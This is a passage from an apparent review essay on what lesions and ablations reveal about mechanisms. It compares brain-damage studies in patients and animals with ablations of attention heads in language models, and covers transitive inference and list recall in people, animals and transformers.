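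In the network, damage to the connections from the letters mostly impaired abstract words, and damage to the clean-up connections mostly impaired concrete ones. Patients show the same contrast. The patient CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete words, while PW read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete words. Each did better than the other on one kind of word, so different amounts of damage to one resource can't easily explain the difference. But the network had no separate component for either kind, since both went through both sets of connections.

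Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", because the two sites contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. That seems right. A double dissociation is still evidence that the two tasks depend differently on the damaged parts, but it doesn't show that each task has its own part.

He also warns that single units in a small network can act like modules. In his simulations of regular and irregular items, double dissociations that appeared in small networks disappeared in larger ones. He recommends using tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs. Plaut's network had ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer, so the warning may apply there too.

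Malharin and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler network, which had no hidden layer and only two sets of connections. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. Removing connections between letters and meaning usually impaired performance on abstract words more than on concrete words, but some copies showed the reverse at each level of damage. Removing connections among the units for meaning almost always impaired performance on concrete words more.

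They count the mixed result as a double dissociation within one set of connections. But they include any copy that made larger errors on one kind of word than on the other, no matter how small the difference, and random damage to 100 copies is likely to produce some that do worse on each kind. The experiment is more convincing as a warning about case studies, because researchers who report only the two most striking patients from a large group may be reporting the extremes of chance variation.

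Dissociations are still useful. Chater also denies that a double dissociation reveals modules, but points out that even a single dissociation can rule out a class of models if none of them can reproduce it. WB's trouble with made-up words, for instance, is hard to explain with some network models of reading.

### Damaging a machine whose design is known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the logic of lesion studies on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of each of the 3,510 transistors in the processor of an early Atari games console, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the processor's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

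Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these removals stopped only one game, so a researcher who didn't know the design might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and no transistor is specialised for a game. Presumably the games use different combinations of these operations, so losing one operation can stop one game and spare another. If disabling one transistor stops only the first of two games and disabling another stops only the second, the results form a double dissociation. This correctly indicates that the games use the chip differently, but it doesn't show what either transistor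 does.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* suggests that its lesion experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but expresses doubt that anyone can find behaviour that uses only one function of a brain. For example, a pigeon that discriminates sequences also has to see the lights, want the food and peck the key.

The chip lesions were hard to interpret partly because researchers scored the damage by whether a game started, a yes-or-no measure that doesn't show what kind of error occurred. If a damaged chip had run a sum and given 913 instead of 1,023, the error would have pointed to a fault in carrying. Researchers can therefore apply signature testing to damaged systems too, by checking which mistakes a lesion causes.

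### Recovery in animals

An animal, unlike a chip, may start to compensate for damage before anyone tests it. The sea slug *Tritonia* swims by repeatedly bending its body. For *Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit* (2016), Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz cut a bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two sides of the slug's brain. The bundle contains the main connections through which C2 neurons excite VSI neurons in the swimming circuit.

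After the cut, the slugs made on average four fewer bends per swim, compared with one fewer in slugs that had the same operation without the cut. By the next day most had recovered, though to widely varying degrees, and a few did not recover at all. Recordings from isolated brains suggested that the recovery came from C2 exciting VSI through other neurons. These indirect routes normally contribute little, but after the cut they became a major source of excitation, and recovery was greater in brains where they strengthened more.

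A slug that has recovered performs as it did before the cut, using a partly different circuit. Testing the slugs only on the second day could therefore show that the direct connections weren't necessary by then, but not that they did nothing before the cut.

Testing immediately after the damage creates the opposite problem. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this after permanent damage to the motor cortex. But silencing a much smaller part of the motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted the rats' timing and paw movements. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days later it pressed the lever as well as before, without having practised in between.

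Otchy and colleagues found the same contrast in zebra finches. Birds that had lost a brain area called Nif sang nearly normally when they resumed singing two days later, but birds sang like beginners when a drug had just silenced Nif. Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which seems to generate the timing of the song. When the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours.

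They propose that HVC can produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing the excitation it normally receives. In a computer model, HVC recovered once its neurons adjusted their thresholds or the strength of their inputs. Nif would then resemble P in the invented network. Removing P stops the network from responding, but if the threshold then falls from 3 to 1, the network can again use X and Y to distinguish AB from the other sequences.

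A deficit that soon disappears doesn't always mean that the lost part played only a supporting role. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion methods, describes the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two areas that control rapid eye movements in primates. Permanent loss of either causes only temporary problems, but loss of both causes lasting ones. Each area seems able to take over from the other, as X and Y can. To tell this kind of compensation apart from the case of Nif, researchers have to remove more than one area or record what the remaining areas do.

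The timing of a test affects what it can show. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of hearing research, reports that impairments are often worst soon after researchers silence the auditory cortex and can keep changing for a long time.

### Compensation in language models

An ablated network doesn't recover over time, because its remaining weights stay the same unless someone retrains it. Its later layers may still compensate immediately, since their activity depends on the input they receive. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this kind of self-repair after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

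They explain it with a simple model. An early part passes on its input u unchanged, as x, and a later part adds a correction f, so the output is

y = x + f

Suppose u is 5. With self-repair, the later part adds nothing while x equals u, so the output is 5. If a researcher sets x to 0, the later part's inputs no longer match, so it adds 5 and the output stays at 5. In a different arrangement, called erasure, the later part always adds −x, so the output is 0 both before and after the ablation.

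In both cases, removing the early part does not change the output, but for different reasons. With self-repair, the early part was producing the answer, and the later part took over when it was removed. With erasure, the later part was already cancelling the early part's contribution. Comparing only the final output before and after an ablation cannot distinguish the two, so researchers also need to measure how the later part responds. McGrath and colleagues report that both patterns closely approximate what happens in real language models.

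X and Y are a third case, because both are active from the start and neither changes when the other is removed. In a network with self-repair, a backup becomes active only after the damage. The indirect connections in the slug *Tritonia* are somewhat similar, although they take hours to strengthen.

It is difficult to match an ablated network with a patient because most patients have had weeks or years to adapt to their damage. A newly ablated network is more like an animal whose brain area has just been silenced. Researchers can retrain the network after the damage, but that may change the impairment. When Welbourne and Lambon Ralph retrained a damaged network for reading single words, a small difference in how well it read different kinds of word became a strong dissociation.

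### Ways to ablate part of a network

What an ablation shows also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing signal. Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average output over many inputs. Resampled ablation replaces it with the part's output on another, randomly chosen input.

The methods give different results for P. Setting P to zero abolishes the response to AB. But P outputs 1 on every input, so replacing its output with the mean or a resampled value changes nothing. Those two results correctly show that P carries no information about the sequence. Zero ablation has an effect because it removes a constant signal that the rest of the network relies on. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, prefers mean ablation for this reason, since later layers adjust to a head's average output during training and zeroing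 it can make the head look more important than it is.

Mean ablation can also create abnormal states. If the four sequences are equally common, the average output of X is 0.25, a value X never produces. That does no harm here, but it might in a network that stores numbers as points on a circle, like those trained on modular addition. The average of all the points is the centre, which doesn't represent any number.

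Resampling gives each part a value it produces in the intact network, but the combination of values may still be new. If X gets the value it had after BA while Y responds to AB, X is 0 and Y is 1, which never happens in the intact network. A later unit that compared X with Y would then produce a signal that it never produces in the intact network. A random draw can also come from another AB trial, in which case the ablation does nothing, so researchers need to average over many draws.

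All three methods can therefore impair a network partly because the replacement values are unlike those it normally processes. To estimate how much of the damage is unspecific, researchers use the same method to ablate the same number of randomly chosen parts from the same layers. They need several random sets because the effect can vary widely between sets. In one test by Wang, ablating 300 neurons chosen for their connections to important heads in a small model removed 4.2 per cent of its ability to copy repeated text. Five random sets of 300 removed a median of 0.9 per cent, but one of them removed 17.9 per cent.

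Random controls don't rule out a part like P, because a random set may not contain one. It helps to measure an unrelated ability as well. Wang found that removing two directions from the activity of another model, Pythia-2.8B, destroyed 86 per cent of its copying ability, while removing two random directions destroyed almost none. But removing the first pair damaged much more than copying. It also raised the model's average negative log-likelihood on ordinary text by 9.7, which means the model gave the correct next token about 16,000 times less probability on average.

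### The induction-head ablations

These tests measure the copying ability that researchers attribute to induction heads. Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. A model can predict only the second block, by copying the first. The gain from repetition is the average negative log-likelihood on the first block minus that on the second. In the intact GPT-2 Small, the two values were 12.6 and 0.2, a gain of 12.4.

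In each of six models, Wang picked the five heads that attended most strongly to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and replaced their outputs with averages. He also ablated a larger community, which he had found by looking for heads whose weights would let them pass information to one another. The community contained most or all of the five. The table shows the percentage of the gain that each ablation removed. The last column is the median for five random sets of heads of the same size as the community, taken from outside it.

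| Model | Five strongest heads | Rest of the community | Whole community | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

The five strongest induction heads thus accounted for between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the gain. The highest figure, for GPT-Neo, is hard to interpret because ablating random sets of 32 heads did about as much damage as ablating its five induction heads. Wang treats that model as a caveat, not as evidence, and without it the range is still 3.6 to 60.8 per cent. A figure above 100 per cent means that repetition had started to make prediction worse.

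The problem with X and Y occurs in GPT-2 Small. Another head in its community attends to the previous token, which is information that induction heads use. Ablating this head alone removed 1.9 per cent of the gain, and ablating the community's other 24 heads, excluding the five, removed 13.5 per cent. Ablating all 25 together removed 72.9 per cent, far more than the sum. Wang takes such results as a sign of redundancy, but they don't show whether the backup heads were already contributing or took over only after the ablation.

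He describes the larger GPT-2 models as extreme cases of compensation. That is plausible, but the five heads he removed are a much smaller share of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads than of GPT-2 Small's 144, so the larger model may have other induction heads that he left in place. Size doesn't fully explain the results either, because Pythia-2.8B, the largest of the six models, lost 41.3 per cent.

A researcher who studied only GPT-2 Large might conclude that its strongest induction heads hardly matter for copying, while one who studied only GPT-2 Small would conclude that copying depends mostly on them. Yet both models might copy by the same steps and differ only in how many heads carry out those steps. The ablations don't settle this, because they don't show what the backup heads do.

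### Matching a damaged brain with a damaged network

Researchers compare the effects of hippocampal lesions in rats, or amnesia in people, with those of ablating parts of a network. If an animal and a network both got worse at discriminating sequences after damage but could still recognise single stimuli, the match would count against the idea that the damage merely made everything harder. It would also rule out any model of the animal that could not produce the impairment. Whether the match is evidence for a shared mechanism depends on how probable it would be without one.

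That probability can be high. In the networks that Bullinaria studied, the items learned first were generally the last to be lost, whether he removed units, removed connections or weakened all the weights. Pigeons have more trouble telling BB from AB than telling AA from AB, so damage almost anywhere might make them fail on BB first. If BB is also harder for a network, the network might fail in the same order for the same reason. The match would then add little to what researchers already knew from the intact systems.

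Damage can also have similar overall effects on different mechanisms. Take the trace memory and the four-bit order memory described earlier, and remove everything each stores about A. Neither loses the ability to tell AB from the other three sequences, because what it stores about B still differs:

| Sequence | Distance from AB in trace memory without A | Distance from AB in order memory without A |
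|---|---|---|
| BB | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| BA | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| AA | 0.70 | 1.00 |

In both memories every distance is smaller than before, so both systems should perform worse, and a researcher who compared only their scores might report matching impairments. But the errors would differ. With trace memory, the damaged system should confuse AB with BB more often than with AA, while with order memory it should confuse AB with each equally often. The comparison would be even more informative if the mechanisms predicted a kind of error that neither system made before the damage.

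Mismatched results need just as much care to interpret. Blocking Si3's connections affects the two swimming sea slugs differently, and ablating five heads has very different effects on two sizes of GPT-2. Both results are good evidence that the implementations differ. They would be evidence that the algorithms differ only if researchers could rule out that one system has more backup for the same steps. That would require removing the backups too and testing both systems at comparable stages of recovery.

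## Transitive inference in animals, people and networks

Transitive inference means working out from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A beats C. Researchers have tested it in healthy animals and people, in rats with brain damage and in networks with ablated attention heads. In the usual version for animals, A to E are five arbitrary pictures or smells. The animal sees two at a time and gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Once the animal has learned these four pairs, the researcher shows it B and D together for the first time.

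The test needs at least five items. A always brings food and E never does, so an animal could choose A over C, or C over E, just by picking the item that has been rewarded more often. B and D are each the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another, so *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* calls B against D the crucial pair.

Many species pass transitive inference tests. Olga Lazareva, who studies pigeons, lists monkeys, rats, pigeons, fish and wasps in Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*. But success depends on the training. According to *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons*, children under seven failed an early verbal version of the test but passed a non-verbal one with practice and feedback.

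People and animals usually do better, and respond faster, on pairs that are further apart in the order, which is called the symbolic distance effect. They also do better on pairs that include the first or last item. Distant pairs include an end item more often, so part of the distance effect may come from the ends. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* used six items, A to F, so B against E is a distant pair with no end item. All four hens beat chance on that pair, but on the closer pairs, only two did on B against D and only one on C against E. Each hen had only 36 test trials, so the difference is suggestive at best.

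### Three ways to choose B over D

An animal could reason from the relations, recalling that B beats C and that C beats D, and inferring that B beats D. It could instead arrange the items along a mental line and compare their positions. Or it could learn a value for each item from the outcomes of choosing it, then pick the item with the higher value.

Reasoning link by link should make distant pairs harder. If each link worked with probability 0.9 and the subject guessed whenever a link failed, accuracy would be 95 per cent on neighbouring items but only 83 per cent on items four places apart. In the usual distance effect, subjects do better on pairs that are farther apart. This is evidence against link-by-link reasoning at the moment of choice, but a subject could have reasoned earlier to put all the items in order, then consulted that order when choosing.

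A mental line and a set of values are harder to tell apart, because both give each item a single number. But a value is learned from rewards, while an item's place on the line represents its rank and need not depend on rewards.

### How item values can produce the inference

Counting rewards can't explain a preference for B over D, since the two are right equally often. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes value transfer theory, which adds that the wrong item in a pair picks up some of the right item's value. B appears beside A, which always brings food, while D appears beside C, which brings food in only one of its two pairs. B therefore ends up with more value than D. But Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) report in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* that models of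 this kind either fail the task or behave unlike living subjects.

A better rule compares the two items in a pair. Every value starts at 0. After each training trial, the right item's value rises and the wrong item's value falls by the same amount:

change = k × [1 − (value of right item − value of wrong item)]

Here k is a small constant. Because every rise comes with an equal fall, the values always add up to 0. Learning stops when the items in every trained pair differ by 1. Only one set of values meets both conditions:

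A = 2, B = 1, C = 0, D = −1, E = −2

These values also have the smallest sum of squares of any that separate each pair by 1. The sum is 10, compared with 30 for the values 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, trace the inference to a preference for small solutions, which many simple learning systems share.

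B's value is 2 higher than D's, although applying the rule never involves comparing the two or linking one relation to another. The values also produce the distance effect. If the probability of choosing the higher item is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−difference), it is 73 per cent for neighbours, 88 per cent for B against D and 98 per cent for A against E.

People and animals must learn more than item values, because both can also learn loops like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Item values can't represent such a loop, because if A's value is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then C's can't be higher than A's. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analyse simple networks that combine item values with a separate memory for each trained pair.

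For five items, A to E, and an amount of pair memory typical of a simple network, their theory gives values of about 1.08, 0.46, 0, −0.46 and −1.08. The values of B and C differ by 0.46, and memory of that pair adds 0.54, for a total margin of 1. B beats D by 0.92, which comes entirely from their values because the network has no memory of that pair.

### Testing values with extra rewards

One way to test a value account is to make a low-ranking item unusually rewarding. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, did this with a list of seven items, A to G. Before teaching the list, they gave a block of trials with only F and G, so F earned many rewards. If value depended on total reward, F should have seemed better than the items above it, which should have disrupted learning. Neither monkeys nor people had trouble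 learning the list.

The comparison rule passes this test. It stops changing the values of F and G once they differ by 1, so F's value never rises above 0.5, however long the block lasts. Because new items start at 0, the rule also predicts that people will prefer F to them only briefly, as they did.

The monkeys' behavior is harder to explain. Over many sessions, they learned to expect new items to be better than F. A picture a monkey has never seen has no value from past rewards, so the monkeys must have learned something about the task beyond the values of particular pictures. Jensen and colleagues interpret this as a general representation of the task, but it might be a simpler habit of choosing whichever picture is new.

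Some species may rely only on item values. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* reports that bees trained with smells chose by associative strength, meaning how strongly each smell had become linked with reward.

### The disconnected hippocampus

Much of the evidence that transitive inference needs the hippocampus comes from an experiment by Dusek and Eichenbaum (1997). Rats with a disconnected hippocampus still chose correctly on the trained pairs but failed on the untrained pair, B against D. A natural interpretation is that the damaged rats could remember separate facts but couldn't combine them.

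The result does rule out the explanation that the damaged rats chose B over C, and C over D, by comparing the items' values. B's value would have to be higher than C's, and C's higher than D's. The difference between B and D would then be larger than the difference within either trained pair, so B against D should have been easier than both. The damaged rats must instead have relied on something specific to each pair.

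Healthy rats may use values. In the example from Cheng and Lippl's theory, removing the item values while keeping the pair memories leaves B ahead of C by 0.54 but leaves no difference between B and D. Losing a mental line or the ability to link relations could have the same effect.

Frank, O'Reilly and Curran (2008), in *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference*, argue that animals can choose B over D by simple reward learning, which depends on the striatum, deep in the brain, and doesn't critically need the hippocampus. In an earlier experiment, they gave people midazolam, a sedative that researchers think disrupts the hippocampus, before training. The drug severely impaired recall but improved the inference. They suggest that people on midazolam relied more on the striatum while learning. With only 11 people for each drug, the improvement needs replication.

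If the hippocampus isn't needed, a value account has to explain why disconnecting it impaired the rats' performance. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* suggests one answer. In that study, people with hippocampal damage more often made circular choices, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and those with more damage made more of them. They had no such trouble saying which of two numbers was larger, though that task was much easier. If the hippocampus helps people form or use values, damage to it could impair transitive inference even in an animal that relies entirely on values.

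There is also evidence that transitive inference involves more than reward. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* cites recordings from monkeys in which neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded during transitive judgments regardless of the items' reward value. The paper also notes that the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex matter for this task in rodents, monkeys and people, but leaves open whether the mechanisms are the same.

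### Recurrent networks that compare across a delay

Kay and colleagues trained recurrent networks on seven items, with a delay between the two items in a pair, so the network had to remember the first until the second appeared. They trained 200 networks of each of ten types, which differed in which connections could change, how strong the connections were at the start, and how heavily training penalised large weights and high activity. All 2,000 networks got every trained pair right, but 327 failed to generalise to all the new pairs. In one type all 200 generalised, and in another only 65 did.

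Some of the successful networks worked by subtraction. The first item moved the network's activity to a point on a line, set by that item's rank. During the delay the activity made half a turn, which reversed its sign, and the second item then added its own rank. With the values used earlier, B moves the activity to 1, the half turn changes this to −1, and D brings it to −2. If D comes first, the result is 2, so the sign shows which item ranks higher.

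Networks with fixed input connections couldn't place the items on a line at the outset. They had to arrange them usefully through their recurrent connections, though many also used a rotation during the delay. All the types of network that Kay and colleagues examined in detail showed the distance effect, so we can't tell from that effect which solution a network used.

The order of the two items distinguished the networks better. The networks that subtracted in this way responded faster when an end item, A or G, came second, because the signal for the first item shrank during the delay. Most others responded faster when the end item came first. Kay and colleagues gave the same task to 392 people and analysed the 292 who did better than chance on the trained pairs. On average, 65 per cent of them were faster when the end item came first.

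This result rules out the most tightly constrained networks with changeable input connections as models of typical human behaviour on this task. It does not rule out equally constrained networks with fixed input connections, which responded faster when the end item came first, as most people did. It also does not rule out subtraction in general, because a network that made the same half turn but strengthened the first item's signal during the delay would respond faster when an end item came first.

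A recurrent network can also learn a new order without a new round of training. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Miconi and Kay (2025), who gave a network a different order in each sequence and let it change its own connections during the sequence. The sequences ended with pairs of items that weren't neighbours in the order, so the network had practice with such pairs, unlike an animal that sees B paired with D for the first time.

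### Transformers under different training

Geerts and colleagues trained small transformers on transitive inference with seven images of handwritten characters. The network saw a series of labelled pairs and then had to say which item in a final pair ranked higher. The researchers changed what the network had to learn while keeping this format:

| Training | New pairs without an end item | Distance effect |
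|---|---|---|
| One fixed order, stored in the weights | Above chance | Yes |
| A new order each time, with questions only about neighbours | Chance | No |
| A new order each time, with questions about all pairs | Above chance | No |
| Predicting numbers from examples of a linear rule | Above chance | Yes |

When the order of the items was fixed, the network generalised to other pairs even though it had been trained only on neighbouring items. Its final activity arranged the pairs roughly by how far apart the two items were. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found something similar in other transformers, whose representations of the items fell along a line in order of rank.

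When the order was new each time, the labelled pairs included the answer to every practice question. A network could therefore use induction heads to find the matching pair and copy its label, and it apparently did. It also did better than chance on new pairs that included A or G, but that didn't require inference, because the top item wins every labelled pair it appears in and the bottom item loses every one.

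The ablations support this explanation, although the most important head paid little attention to the matching pair. Removing that head, one of eight in the second layer, badly damaged performance, while removing any other head alone had little effect. When Geerts and colleagues kept only the important head and one other, the network did better the more strongly the other head attended to the matching pair. They conclude that one head passes on essential information while the others find the match. But they used zero ablation, which can't show whether the important head did more than supply a constant signal, like unit P in the previous section.

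The network in the last row of the table had been trained to work out a linear rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. It had no training on transitive inference. When it was given labelled pairs, the same ability could give each item a score, much as the comparison rule does, but without changing any weights. Geerts and colleagues found no induction heads in this network.

They also tested large language models, which had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all the models did better when told to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle. This fits the idea that a line helps, but a circle may just be a confusing way to think about an order from smallest to largest.

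### When greater distance makes the task harder

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found that the distance effect can reverse. Forty people learned the order of seven pictures from feedback and, when tested on them, were more accurate on pairs further apart in the order. They then compared new pictures while the screen showed which picture ranked above which. On this test they were slower and less accurate on pairs further apart, as one would expect if they were following the relations link by link.

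Language models showed the same reversal. In 15 of the 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between items when the models compared, for example, the populations of real countries from memory, and fell with distance when the prompt gave invented relations between people's heights.

The researchers then intervened in small transformers they had trained to write out reasoning steps. Erasing the part of the activity that encoded rank in a familiar order made the networks much worse at comparing familiar items, but left their step-by-step answers largely intact. Ablating two attention heads that read the relations in the prompt had the opposite effect. The language model Qwen3-32B showed the same double dissociation when the researchers ablated 32 of its 4,096 heads.

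Russin and colleagues compare erasing rank in the networks to disconnecting the hippocampus in rats. The likeness is incomplete. The damaged rats could still choose correctly between the neighbouring items they had been trained on, but the main network results combine only pairs of items two to six places apart, so they don't show whether the networks could still compare neighbours.

The researchers also compare ablating the reading heads with damage to the prefrontal cortex, which left patients unable to put names in order when the relations came in a scrambled sequence. This similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any system that reasons from a list of relations will fail if it can't use the list.

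### Which mechanisms the evidence rules out

The reversed distance effect is evidence that people don't use only item values or a ready-made mental line, because either would make distant pairs easier even when the relations are new. People must have at least one other method, and link-by-link reasoning predicts both their errors and their response times. The same argument applies to the language models that showed the reversal.

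Russin and colleagues know of no other animal that has shown a reversed distance effect, but the standard experiments train animals on the relations for many trials, which gives them time to learn a value for each item or arrange the items in a line. A fair test would have to present new relations and test the animal on them before it had much chance to do either. Until someone runs such a test, the usual distance effect suggests that animals don't reason link by link when they choose, but not that they can't.

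When B and D have been rewarded equally often, a count of rewards can't explain why an animal passes. For three of the four hens, the researchers could also rule out the proportion of rewards each item had actually brought as an explanation. The monkeys' preference for new items over F suggests that they learned more than the values of particular items. For healthy rats, the evidence doesn't rule out any of the three mechanisms.

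Researchers can rule out more mechanisms in artificial networks. The transformer that learned only to match and copy failed on pairs without an end item, so it had neither a usable line along which the items of a new order were arranged nor values for those items. The transformer with a fixed order answered without writing out any steps, so it didn't need explicit reasoning. Neither result shows how rats or pigeons solve the task, but the second shows that passing the test and producing a distance effect are poor evidence of reasoning in any species.

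### A similar task that animals often fail

Lazareva points out that animals that pass transitive inference tests often fail transitivity tasks, in which they learn which pictures go together. An animal might learn to match a triangle with a red square, and the red square with a cross. The researcher then shows it the triangle and lets it choose between the cross and a circle. Animals often treat the triangle and the cross as unrelated. Lazareva concludes in Popular Science that researchers need more evidence before they treat the two tasks as tests of the same ability.

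Item values are one possible reason for the difference. Suppose the cross goes with the triangle and the circle goes with the star. If the cross has the higher value, an animal that relies on values will choose it after both the triangle and the star. Adding a value for the first picture doesn't help, because it raises the total for both choices equally.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove a general version of this for a class of simple learning models. On new pairs, these models can only add up a value for each item, so they can extend an order but can't work out which items belong to the same group. An animal that passed the ordering task by item values alone would have the same limitation, so testing the same animals on both tasks would be more informative than showing that another species chooses B over D.

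## Recall of lists in people and language models

Unlike transitive inference, which tests whether a subject can work out an order, recall tests whether it remembers one. In serial recall, people have to repeat a list of words in its original order. In free recall, they can say the words in any order, but the order they use usually still reflects the order they studied.

Suppose that someone studies a list of five words, A to E, and has just recalled C. The lag is +1 if she says D next, −1 if she says B, and +2 if she says E. For each lag, researchers plot the number of times people made that transition divided by the number of times they could have. As Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) describe in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, people tend to recall words one after another if they studied them close together, which psychologists call temporal contiguity,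 and they move forward through the list more often than backward. The curve therefore peaks at +1 and falls off gradually on both sides.

According to *Time is of the essence*, people usually recall a list of four to six items from the first item forward, but often start with the last item when the list is longer.

Psychologists disagree about what causes contiguity. In *Temporal contiguity in incidentally encoded memories*, Healey asks whether it comes from automatic processes that operate whenever people form memories, or from strategies for memorising a list. *RECAPP-XPR* describes another possibility, that later words remind people of earlier ones during study, so the links between neighbouring words form before recall begins.

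### The context maintenance and retrieval model

The context maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, is an influential account of free recall. It assumes that people carry a context, a record of recent experience that changes gradually. During study, each word pulls the context towards its own representation:

new context = ρ × old context + β × word

The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how far the context moves, and ρ keeps its overall size at 1. If β is 0.6 and the words have nothing in common, ρ is 0.8. After A, B and C, the context contains 0.60 of C, 0.48 of B, 0.38 of A and 0.51 of whatever came before the list.

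So far this is a set of fading traces, much like the trace memory that Ghirlanda and colleagues propose for animals. But CMR also links each word, in both directions, to the context just before it appeared. For example, it links C to the context after B, and D to the context after C.

Recalling C therefore brings back two things: C's own representation, which the person had before the experiment, and the context stored with C. CMR mixes them into the current context:

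new context = ρ × old context + β × [(1 − γ) × word + γ × stored context]

The constant γ sets the share of the stored context, and β can differ from its value during study. The model then compares the new context with the context stored with each word. The better the match, the more likely the person is to recall that word next.

This table gives the matches after she recalls C, with γ at 0.8, leaving out what remains of the old context:

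| Word | Match with C itself | Match with the context stored with C | Match with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

With moderate randomness in recall, she would say D next 62 per cent of the time, B 19 per cent, E 14 per cent and A 5 per cent. The stored context favours B and D equally. The forward bias comes from C itself, which entered the context only after she had studied it, so only the later words are linked to it.

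Other settings give very different curves. If β is 1 and γ is 0, the context after each word is just that word, and the model recalls the list in order without skipping. Ji-An and colleagues show that a β of 0.7 gives a more human-like curve. CMR can therefore fit anything from a gentle slope to a single spike, so a good fit to a network is less informative than it may seem.

### How an induction head works

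A language model has a similar task when a sequence starts to repeat. After A B C D B, it should predict C. An induction head can make this prediction, but it depends on a head in an earlier layer, because each position starts with information about only its own token and place. Ji-An and colleagues describe two circuits that researchers have found in small transformers with two attention layers.

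In the first circuit, a head in the first layer copies each token to the position after it, so position 3 holds both its own token, C, and the token before it, B. When the model reaches the second B, at position 5, the induction head in the second layer forms a query for positions that follow a B. This query matches the key at position 3. The head then copies the value there, C, to position 5, which raises C's score as the next token.

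The second circuit uses positions instead. At position 5, the first-layer head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, B, at position 2, and copies information about that position to position 5. The induction head's query then matches the key at position 3, the position after 2, and the head copies C as before.

Both circuits predict C, so the prediction can't show which one a model uses. Activation patching could distinguish them, because replacing the first-layer head's output at position 5 would change only the second circuit's prediction, and replacing its output at position 3 would change only the first's.

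### Matching the parts

Ji-An and colleagues propose that CMR works like the second circuit:

| Step | Second induction circuit | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| Marking each place in the list | Code for the position | Context just before the word |
| First retrieval | The current token retrieves the position of its earlier copy | The recalled word retrieves the context stored with it |
| Combining information | The model adds the result to what the current position holds | The model mixes the result into the current context |
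| Second retrieval | The position retrieves the token that came next | The context retrieves words with similar stored contexts |
| Output | Scores for possible next tokens | Probabilities of recalling each word |

The two retrieval steps have the most precise parallel. When CMR retrieves the context for a recalled word, it computes a sum over all the words on the list:

retrieved context = sum of (similarity to the recalled word × context stored with that word)

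An attention head does much the same if its keys are the words and its values are the contexts. The main difference is that a standard head first turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1.

The mapping between the induction head and CMR is weaker for the forward step. The induction head moves from position 2 to exactly position 3. In CMR, the stored context points equally to the words on either side of the recalled word, and the forward bias comes from that word's own representation. Ji-An and colleagues assign this representation to a feed-forward layer, which the two-layer induction circuit doesn't need. CMR also has to build its context one word at a time, whereas a transformer gets the position codes for the whole sequence at once.

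Researchers gave language models a random sequence of tokens twice, averaged each attention head's match scores by lag, and adjusted four settings of CMR to fit each head's curve. For the 20 strongest induction heads across 12 models, the mean squared error was 0.11, against 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable settings. But CMR also fitted a head that attended to earlier copies of the current token and not to the tokens that followed them, so a good fit doesn't show that a head retrieves the next item.

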